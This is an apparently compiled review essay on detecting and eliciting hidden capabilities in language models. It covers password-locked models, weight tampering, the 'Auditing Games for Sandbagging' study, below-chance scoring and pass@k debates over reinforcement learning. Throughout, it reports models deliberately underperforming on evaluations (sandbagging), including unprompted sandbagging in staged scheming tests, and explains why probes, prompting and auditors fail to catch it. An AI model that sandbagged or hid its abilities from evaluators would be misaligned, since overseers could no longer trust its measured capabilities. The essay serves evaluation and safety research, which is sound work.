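Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, at 2 bits per question, and after 100 examples both need only 0.2 bits for a new question. If the first improves all at once after four examples and the second improves steadily over all 100, the first has absorbed about 7 bits and the second about 90. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first looks much more like a model that already had the skill.

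Donoway and colleagues also explain why learning from a few examples doesn't prove that a model already had a skill, because one example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about a rule. Suppose a code shifts every letter forward by a fixed number of places between 1 and 25. A model that can shift letters but doesn't know the number will fail on nearly every message. One solved message reveals the number, which is less than 5 bits of information, and the model then gets every message right. The training revealed the model's ability to shift letters but taught it the number. In programming, one example provides very little of the information needed, so success after a few examples is much stronger evidence that the model already had the skill.

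When a model improves after training on bad examples, the improvement is harder to explain as teaching. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the same weak answers the models had been trained to imitate. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though the examples were no better than what the models already produced. The effect is larger in models that have undergone *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that for models treated with earlier unlearning methods, training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was enough to restore their original scores on hazardous biology. General articles are unlikely to have taught the models so much specialised biology, but *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that a model that had never seen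 the forbidden material could learn some of it from related text.

The case that grafting reveals a skill is stronger, because grafting doesn't use the correct answers to the test questions. It writes the same values into the model for every question, so those values can't specify A for one question and C for the next. Random directions of the same size recovered almost nothing, so the recovery wasn't something any disturbance of that size would have produced.

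Transfer between subjects is further evidence that the locked model already has the knowledge. Le and colleagues took models locked on two subjects, found the direction using one, and tested it on the other. Recovery averaged between 91 and 98 per cent across four model sizes. A direction found with school-science questions could bring out knowledge of hazardous biology, which those questions could not plausibly have taught. The direction seems to control whether the model withholds its answers, whatever the subject.

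The locked scores were good evidence of hidden knowledge in these models before anyone grafted anything. Le and colleagues describe the scores as near chance, which is 25 per cent on four-option questions. But the password raised the score by at least 77 percentage points in all eleven models, so no locked score can have been above 23 per cent, and the largest model's was at most 2 per cent. A model that guesses won't be wrong 98 per cent of the time, so the largest model must have had information about which answers were right. The same argument wouldn't work for a lock that imitates honest guessing.

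### The control that is missing

To find out whether a method teaches a skill, evaluators need the known-guesser control, in which they apply the same method to a model that never had the skill. If one example raises a locked model's score by 40 points and raises the score of a model without the skill by 2, the example can't have taught much. If both scores rise by 40, the gain didn't depend on a hidden skill. The main experiments by Greenblatt's, Le's and Niyigaba's groups don't include this control. Controls that use random directions or random heads aren't a substitute, because they change the method but still apply it to a model that has the skill.

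Greenblatt's group came close to running this comparison by accident. Pythia-1B often made no real attempt at the tasks, so they trained it on good answers before using it as the weak model. For coding, they set aside about 380 of their 3,837 problems for this training, and Pythia-1B still wrote poor code afterwards. The locked DeepSeek model recovered most of its skill from a single example. This difference is good evidence that the example didn't teach the DeepSeek model to program, but the comparison isn't clean, because Pythia-1B has a seventh as many weights and may learn more slowly.

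*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a proper version of the control in a toy setting. Researchers trained models on stories that included plot twists, trained away the ability to produce twists, and then tried to restore it with more twist stories. They gave the same final training to a model that had never seen a twist. This control model learned too, so success after training wasn't enough to show that a model had once had the ability. The evidence was that the first group learned from far fewer examples and ended up predicting the stories better.

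For password-locked models, the ideal control would be a model of the same size and design that had never been exposed to the skill. Training one is expensive, and it may be impossible to remove every trace of programming or biology from a large collection of text. For factual knowledge, questions like the ones about invented rivers would be a cheaper check, but they wouldn't detect a method that teaches a general skill such as writing code.

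### Prompting as a floor and tampering as a ceiling

Evaluators want to know how much they might be missing. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that testing prompts can only give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. They propose also tampering with the model by changing its weights or activations. Tampering is more powerful than prompting alone, so if it brings out little, prompting probably won't bring out much more. Le and colleagues describe the results as upper-bound estimates, but Che and colleagues' term, "conservative estimates", is safer.

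They tested the idea on 65 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after trying to make each one forget hazardous biology. One version's score on WMDP's biology questions had fallen from 70 to 26 per cent. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 28 per cent, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute on 60.

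This pattern is strong, but it isn't an upper bound, because an upper bound has no exceptions and here there were one and five. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, was another exception, scoring 75 per cent with the best prompt-based attack and 71 per cent with the best tampering attack. The exceptions were much larger for the locked Mistral models in Niyigaba's study, where five solved examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning by about 19 points on one model and 30 on the other. Fine-tuning is also a search, and it can fail because of too few examples, poor examples or a lock that resists it. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate should take the higher of the two results, which won't always come from tampering.

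Tampering can also give a figure that is too high. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology papers, which may have taught them something that no prompt could have brought out. The original model's score rose only from 70 to 71 per cent under tampering, so the papers apparently added little to what it already knew. This is only a partial check, because it doesn't show how much the papers would have taught a model that knew no biology.

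The lower bound holds only if the evaluator has ruled out leaked answers and lucky prompts. Neither bound covers a model with tools. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from a search engine or a scaffold, so a model could exceed the estimated upper bound once someone connected it to other software.

### How real concealment might differ

A password lock can be a very simple mechanism, because the model only has to check for a string and choose between two ways of answering. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that when a skill is hidden for other reasons, whether the model shows it might depend on the context in much more complicated ways. Their models had also recently trained on the task they were hiding, which may have made the skill easier to elicit. A skill that a model learned incidentally, from a small part of its original training text,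 could be harder to elicit.

They checked one of these worries by training small models with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying a chain of simple functions to a list of digits. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but they all unlocked, and the number of examples was still small.

Le and colleagues removed the password in another experiment. They used rewards to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested that it was being evaluated, with the suggestion worded differently each time. The model got 85 per cent right without such a cue and 4 per cent with one. Grafting recovered nearly the whole gap, so the method doesn't depend on a fixed string. But they also trained models to hide their ability in freely written answers, where no single token gives the answer. In three of the four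 cases where this training worked, they found no edit that restored the ability and kept the text fluent.

An evaluator also has to know what kind of concealment to look for. Grafting worked well when the direction came from models with the same kind of concealment, but a direction taken from models prompted to answer badly recovered almost nothing from models with a trained lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of reasoning about their situation. Nobody would have a password that reveals such a model's true score, and the evaluator might never have seen it answer honestly.

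## The sandbagging audit, and whether a rising score proves a motive

Researchers who build password-locked models know that the models are hiding a skill, but an evaluator who receives an unfamiliar model has to work out from its behaviour whether it is hiding one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well people can do this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which they had trained to underperform, and a blue team of about the same size tried to identify which ones.

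Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers, each locked with a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks and Oak on only one. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had made them look odd to see whether the blue team would wrongly flag them as sandbaggers. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched into Chinese, Greek or Arabic. Yew was a copy of a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed about nine times its real size. The blue team also had the unpadded original for comparison, and knew that it did not sandbag.

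The tasks were multi-step reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), programming (BigCodeBench), difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond), hacking puzzles that require tools (Intercode CTF), and noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one or more of these with its password than without it. An honest model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from.

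In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers. To win, they had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50 per cent confident that each honest model was sandbagging, with evidence that a referee could follow.

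| Model | Type | Blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second, whereas calling every model honest would have got three right. In their first report, they named Cedar as the only model that should be deployed. Their percentages probably exaggerate how sure they were, because the rules rewarded extreme answers, but the ranking was bad too.

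### Reading, prompting and probing

The blue team had done better in a practice game with simpler models. They caught one sandbagger there by reading the code it wrote, which contained mistakes that looked deliberate, such as dropping the last row of a table. But an automated search for signs of deliberate failure in that game flagged an honest, unmodified model 73 times, far more than any other model.

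In the main game, reading transcripts mostly produced false alarms. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's science answers found its score of 49.9 per cent suspiciously close to 50, as if Baobab had aimed for a middling result. The blue team distrusted Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Small models often do that, but the team thought Yew was large.

The auditors relied most on prompting. They added sixteen texts to the models' instructions, including psalms and orders to answer badly. A psalm shouldn't help an honest model, they reasoned, so any gain would suggest a hidden ability. But some honest models improved at least as much as the sandbagging ones, even with irrelevant text. After the game, the researchers compared all the results and found no significant difference between gains on tasks where a model was sandbagging and gains on tasks where it wasn't.

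One of the largest gains was in noughts and crosses, where Maple's success rate rose from 5 to 48 per cent after the blue team showed it a successful game. The blue team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the opponent always answered the same moves in the same way, so Maple could do well by copying the example. Part of the gain also came from seeing how to use the game's tools correctly.

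Probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. The team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when told to play an honest character from its activations when told to play a dishonest one. The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak. The team could see the effect of the double negatives but had no clean way to correct for it, so they gave the probes little weight.

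After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the sandbaggers' weights, hoping to disrupt whatever held their scores down. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9 per cent on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4 per cent where it wasn't. The results varied too much to identify a sandbagger reliably.

### Training raised honest scores too

In the second phase, the blue team trained every suspect except Yew repeatedly on one correct answer that a stronger model had given to a test question. The training raised Cedar's scores above what it achieved with its password, and the team changed their minds about Cedar. They had no time to train Yew or to try the method on the hacking puzzles, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

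But Baobab also gained 10 points on the science questions, so the team kept accusing it of sandbagging. The small model they knew to be honest gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard. It gained just as much there from a programming example, so the improvement can't have depended on learning the answer to a reasoning question.

Some of these gains may be luck, because the team saved the model at several stages of training and kept the version that scored best on the evaluation. If a model gets half of 100 questions right on average, its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If ten versions varied independently by that much, the best would score nearly 8 points too high on average. The versions wouldn't be independent, so the effect would be smaller, and testing the chosen version on held-out questions would remove it.

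Even when a model is known to be sandbagging, its gain from training can overstate how much ability it was hiding. Oak solved 28 per cent of the hacking puzzles by default, 41 per cent with its password and about 63 per cent after training. The model it came from solved 56 per cent. The password therefore accounts for only 13 of the roughly 35 points that Oak gained after training. The next 15 points, which bring Oak level with the original model, may be recovery from damage done by the training that produced Oak, or hidden ability that the password doesn't release. The last 7 exceed the original model's score, so they could come from skills learned in training, chance or an ability that nobody had tried to hide.

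Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, write that password-locking is "not structurally different to benign under-elicitation", because in both cases the model does better in some circumstances than in others. They think the red team should have either trained the honest models on each task beforehand, to use up the easy gains, or required sandbaggers to think of themselves as underperforming. They concede that the first remedy wouldn't help with a real model, which may have many abilities that its developer never brought out.

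They also suspect that Cedar and Oak had no such conception of themselves. If so, even the game's true sandbaggers had no reason of their own for underperforming. A perfect score would have shown that the blue team could find abilities that appear only under certain conditions, but not that it could recognise a motive. On Harding and Sharadin's account, too, a model can fail to try without concealing anything.

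### How common sandbagging is

A gain is stronger evidence of sandbagging if honest models rarely gain as well. The audit was too small to estimate how often they do, since it covered only ten models, including those in the practice game, and one blue team. Suppose, for illustration, that after training on one example, 90 per cent of sandbaggers and 20 per cent of honest models gain at least 10 points. A gain of that size would then multiply the odds of sandbagging by 90/20, or 4.5.

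What the odds come to depends on where they started:

| Sandbaggers per 1,000 models | Sandbaggers that gain | Honest models that gain | Chance that a model that gains is a sandbagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 360 | 120 | 75% |
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 198 | 4% |

In the top row, two in five models are sandbaggers, the same share as in the main game. An auditor who learned to trust the method there would be badly wrong under the conditions in the bottom row, where 198 of the 207 accused models are honest. Nobody knows which row best matches the models that companies release.

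Testing a model on more tasks makes a false accusation more likely. If an honest model has a 20 per cent chance of a large gain on each of five tasks, and the chances are independent, it has a 67 per cent chance of a large gain on at least one. The blue team faced this problem because it had to reach an overall verdict on each model from its results on several tasks.

Auditors could require a larger gain. Suppose half of sandbaggers gain at least 30 points, but only 2 per cent of honest models do. With 100 sandbaggers per 1,000 models, 50 sandbaggers and 18 honest models would reach that threshold, so 74 per cent of accusations would be correct. The other 50 sandbaggers would go undetected, including any that hide a modest but important part of their ability.

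It is better to compare a model with one that is known to be honest and is otherwise as similar as possible. The researchers found that even gains from prompting became informative when they compared each model with its version from before the red team's training. An outside auditor would rarely have that earlier version.

Finding no gain is more informative under the assumed rates. If 100 of every 1,000 models are sandbaggers, only 10 of the 730 models that don't gain are sandbaggers, or 1.4 per cent. This figure assumes that real sandbaggers respond to training as readily as password-locked ones do, which is one of the audit's main uncertainties.

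### Removing sandbagging without proving it

Because detecting sandbagging proved so hard, the paper suggests that developers look into training models on examples of correct performance on a dangerous-capability test before measuring their scores. If this works, it removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance, so the developer doesn't need to determine which it was.

The examples apparently have to come from the test itself. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks hardly changed its puzzle score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't bring out any hidden ability, although earlier studies had found that it could. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no reference answer to train on. Rewards could replace examples if somebody can judge the results and the model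 succeeds at least sometimes. A model might also do well whenever it recognises that it is being trained and underperform elsewhere.

This advice suits a developer who mainly worries about missing a dangerous ability. It suits a buyer or a scientist less well, because a score measured after training may partly reflect what the model learned from that training. In noughts and crosses, for example, training on one successful game raised most models' scores to nearly 100 per cent, which they could achieve by repeating the moves from that game.

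Detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out. A developer who trains sandbagging away without noticing it has an accurate score for one test, but no warning that the model may be deceptive in other ways. The paper also notes that outside testers often can't train a model at all.

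### Scores too low for guessing

A score well below chance suggests that a model has the knowledge it fails to show. Psychologists have long used such scores to catch people who fake memory loss or poor eyesight. Someone who can't tell which of two pictures is right should still pick the right one about half the time. Someone who picks it much less often probably recognises it and avoids it. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this principle to language models.

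Suppose a model gets 10 right out of 100 questions with four options each. A guesser would average 25, and its chance of getting 10 or fewer is

P(10 or fewer) = Σ C(100, *i*) × 0.25^*i* × 0.75^(100 − *i*), for *i* from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.00014

or about 1 in 7,300. If the model avoids every answer it knows and guesses the rest, a score of 10 suggests that it knows about 60 of the 100 answers. It would then guess at the other 40 and get a quarter of them right.

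Even so, a score this low doesn't prove that the model is avoiding the answers. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which proposes a similar calculation for hearing tests, warns that technical or procedural mistakes can push a score below chance. If the answer key is off by one letter, listing B wherever the answer is A, a model that knows every answer will score zero while doing its best. Trick questions, such as the one about the car wash, can also cause below-chance scores.

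A score above that level doesn't rule out sandbagging either. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that many people who fake an impairment answer at random, and the test misses them. Small language models told to do badly also seem to avoid scoring that low, though probably not on purpose. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B followed such an instruction by favouring certain positions in the list of options. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always picks the same position will score about 25 per cent, as it would by guessing.

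The below-chance signal is also absent when a capable model scores about as well as a weaker one. If a model could get 80 questions right and gets 45, its score is far above chance and looks like an honest result from a less able model. In the audit, Cedar got 37 per cent of the four-option science questions right without its password. The honest model, Yew, scored lower, at 26 per cent, and neither score was below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

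### Sandbagging that nobody requested

Most of the published evidence that frontier models, the most capable models of their time, sandbag without being told to comes from staged scenarios. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave models arithmetic problems and a document describing the consequences of a high score. Some models did worse when the document said a high score would lead to training that removed the skill than when it gave them a reason to do well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so even when the researchers hadn't given it a goal to protect.

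The comparison is good evidence that these models could do better than they did, since only the stated consequences changed. The motive is less clear. A model may have underperformed to keep its skill, or it may have taken the document as a hint about what the people running the test wanted. Models learn to look for such hints because users often leave part of a request unstated. The scenario also gave the models a reason to do badly, so we can't infer from the result how often models sandbag in ordinary evaluations.

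Some later studies go further and tell the model what to do. *Propensities Please* (October 2026) describes a test that instructs the model to underperform covertly because a high score would get it modified. A low score on this test shows that a model can and will follow such instructions, but not that it would choose to underperform on its own.

Developers also look for sandbagging in their own evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company thinks a model might not always put a plan to sandbag into words, but would be unlikely to sandbag without ever doing so. He doubts that this will stay true as models improve. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* similarly says that current models probably couldn't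 hide sandbagging reliably without special training, but offers no strong assurance of this. A search for stated plans would also have missed Cedar.

Later reports on Anthropic's models address the question only indirectly. *claude opus 4 8 the system card*, a commentary on the company's safety report for Claude Opus 4.8, notes that the model remarked more often than other recent models that it was being tested. A model that wants to sandbag has to recognise a test, but recognising one isn't evidence that it wants to do badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". That judgement compares the model overall with earlier ones, so it doesn't establish how often any of them sandbag.

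A plan to fail, stated in a model's written reasoning, is better evidence of motive if that reasoning affects the answer. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether it does. The researchers used prompts designed to induce sandbagging, then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written under normal conditions. In nearly every case, the model went back to giving the right answer. The paper concludes that the models were choosing wrong answers and that their reasoning faithfully showed the choice.

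This shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but it may not show that the stated plan did. If the replacement text works through the problem correctly, it could lead to the right answer no matter what caused the wrong one. Deleting only the sentences about the plan would be a more direct test.

Asking the model is even less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the red team used to make both Cedar and Oak, gave false confessions in response to three of them, including that its training had taught it to imitate a weaker AI. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the blue team had used as their example of an honest model, gave false confessions in response to six.

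## Maths problems attempted many times

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model can solve a hard maths problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A model that succeeds in only two attempts out of a hundred therefore isn't necessarily holding anything back. Researchers measure what a model can do given enough chances using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

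They could sample exactly *k* answers to each problem and check whether any is right, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Following a method that Mark Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, they usually sample a larger number of answers, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then work out how often a random selection of *k* of those answers would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

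C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the share of selections in which every answer is wrong. With 2 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 2 per cent. At *k* = 50, the probability that a selection includes neither correct answer is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25 per cent, so pass@50 is about 75 per cent. This is only a rough estimate for a single problem. If the model's true success rate were 2 per cent, 50 new attempts would include a correct answer about 64 per cent of the time. Over many problems, such errors tend to cancel out.

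A model with no ability at a task can still get a high pass@k by guessing. On four-option questions, random guessing gives at least one right answer in ten tries about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75^10). The evaluator uses the answer key to pick out the correct attempt, much as an evaluator who tries many prompts can pick out the one that scored best by luck.

### Base models given enough attempts

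Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. This training greatly improves scores in maths and programming. Pass@k became central to a dispute over whether it gives the base model (the model before this training) new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For maths, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Their six maths benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American competition. They also tested programming and problems with pictures, using starting models that already had some other fine-tuning.

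The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The group also followed Qwen2.5-7B through its training, with these results in per cent:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
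|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, the model became nearly three times as likely to succeed on one attempt, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 5 percentage points. The pattern is weaker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where models trained with six different algorithms all scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts.

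Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model find solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some others. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The trained model's solutions were also about as predictable to the base model as its own most likely ones, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can show a gain when training adds something new.

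The AIME count alone would be poor evidence of ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 tries. It would be expected to get about 19 of the 30 problems right, as many as the trained model did. The researchers therefore removed the problems that seemed easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had solved seven of these. At least one solution was sound for five of the seven, and one other case was ambiguous. This is good evidence that the base model wasn't just guessing, but it covers very few problems.

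### Requiring sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. On one AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a curve, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and wrongly treated the point where the diagonals cross as lying on the curve, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

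Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an answer only if the chain of thought is also correct. If only one of the two right answers in the earlier example had a correct chain of thought, the score at 50 attempts would fall from 75 to 50 per cent.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on maths problems, taking up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is especially useful because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and another older set, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

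There were too many solutions for people to read, so a smaller language model judged each one three times. The researchers checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand and reported results under strict and lenient rules for combining the three. Judging errors still matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the judge passes a flawed solution one time in ten, and its errors are independent. It would then pass one in 1,000 flawed solutions all three times, so among 200 flawed solutions there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Such errors would make the base model look better than it is. The judge might also be biased towards the trained model's fuller style, which would exaggerate the gap between the two models.

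Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning 20 per cent, and that one solution in ten is sound. The average reward is 0.27. Sound solutions score 0.63 above that on average and unsound ones 0.07 below, so training makes the sound ones more common. The argument fails where a shortcut gives the right answer as often as sound reasoning does. It also needs some sound solutions to start with, so it is compatible with Yue's view that training brings out abilities the base model already had. They disagree instead about the problems that the base model never solved soundly in 1,024 attempts.

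### Whether the training adds abilities

It is hard to show by sampling that a model would never solve a problem, since even UNIFORM, the imaginary model that picks tokens at random, would eventually write a correct proof. To claim that a base model already had an ability, we have to set a limit on the number of attempts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable after the base model had failed them in all 256 attempts, while others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones. But some of the apparent gains may be due to chance. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 0.2 per cent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it may then succeed in the next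 256 attempts without any training. Sampling the base model a second time would show how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result of the paper's other experiment, in which training only on problems with no correct answers in eight tries raised the total on difficult benchmarks above the base model's.

Another possibility is that the training teaches models to combine simple skills they already have, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and will have a 22 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem in about one attempt in three. The ability to solve the whole problem is then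 new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments support this kind of combination, while it remains unclear how far models can learn completely new skills.

Studies of models' internals also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the model's processing.

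Better scores may not reflect better reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained models on two puzzles, one of which was to choose the best schedule of activities. They found that scores often rose because training had strengthened superficial rules of thumb. However, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that on the hardest level of a maths benchmark, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent and two measures of reasoning quality rose with it.

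The design of the training also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is useful for extending what a model can do, but it would be a poor way to elicit a latent capability, because the teacher may have supplied it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes much of the conflict between studies to differences in how well the base model already suited the task. Yue's conclusion therefore seems right for many ordinary training runs, but too strong as a general claim about reinforcement learning.

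### Rewards that ignore the answer

If training only brings out what a model can already do, the rewards may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured how much its score on MATH-500 rose from a starting point of 49.4 per cent:

| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
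| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Answers with the final result in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. They also serve as a control for training with correct rewards, which gained 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did.

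Shao and colleagues suggest that the training brought out a latent habit. Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it cannot run it. It was right in 60.9 per cent of answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. The researchers also raised the model's scores by prompting it to use code, so the habit probably helps.

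Using code more often doesn't account for the whole gain. If 65 per cent of answers have code, the accuracies with and without code give an overall score of 49.4 per cent, the model's starting score. If every answer had code, the score would be 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. The actual gain was 21.4 points, so something else must have changed too.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because the training algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. With a typical limit of 20 per cent either way, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, and on average this pushes the probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, so it gets no one-sided push. Training on random rewards therefore tends to make a model do more of whatever it already does most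 confidently.

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than those models got in official or standardised tests. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, the starting score here should have been about 64.3 per cent instead of 49.4. Random rewards would then have added about 6.5 points, and correct ones about 14. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group describe an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points without training, so changing the prompt could apparently have achieved much of what the random rewards did.

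### A habit or a memory

A model could also be reciting the answers it gives most confidently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the test, a problem researchers call contamination. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and had them continue from there. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent.

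In one example, Qwen2.5-7B received only the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such *n* make 2^24 a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Nobody should be able to answer half a question by skill alone, just as nobody should be able to answer a question about invented rivers that way. On LiveMathBench, whose problems date from after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and got 2 per cent right.

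This shows that Qwen had seen much of the test, but not that memory caused the gains from random rewards. To check that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, past the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made the model much worse. Shao's own results on AIME 2025 point the same way:

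| Test | Prediction if random rewards bring out a general habit | Prediction if they bring out memories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Large gain | Large gain | 21.4 points |
| AIME 2025, newer than the model | Clear gain | Little or no gain | Between −0.4 and 4.5 points for rewards other than correct answers |
| Newly generated arithmetic | Clear gain | Little or no gain | No reliable gain |

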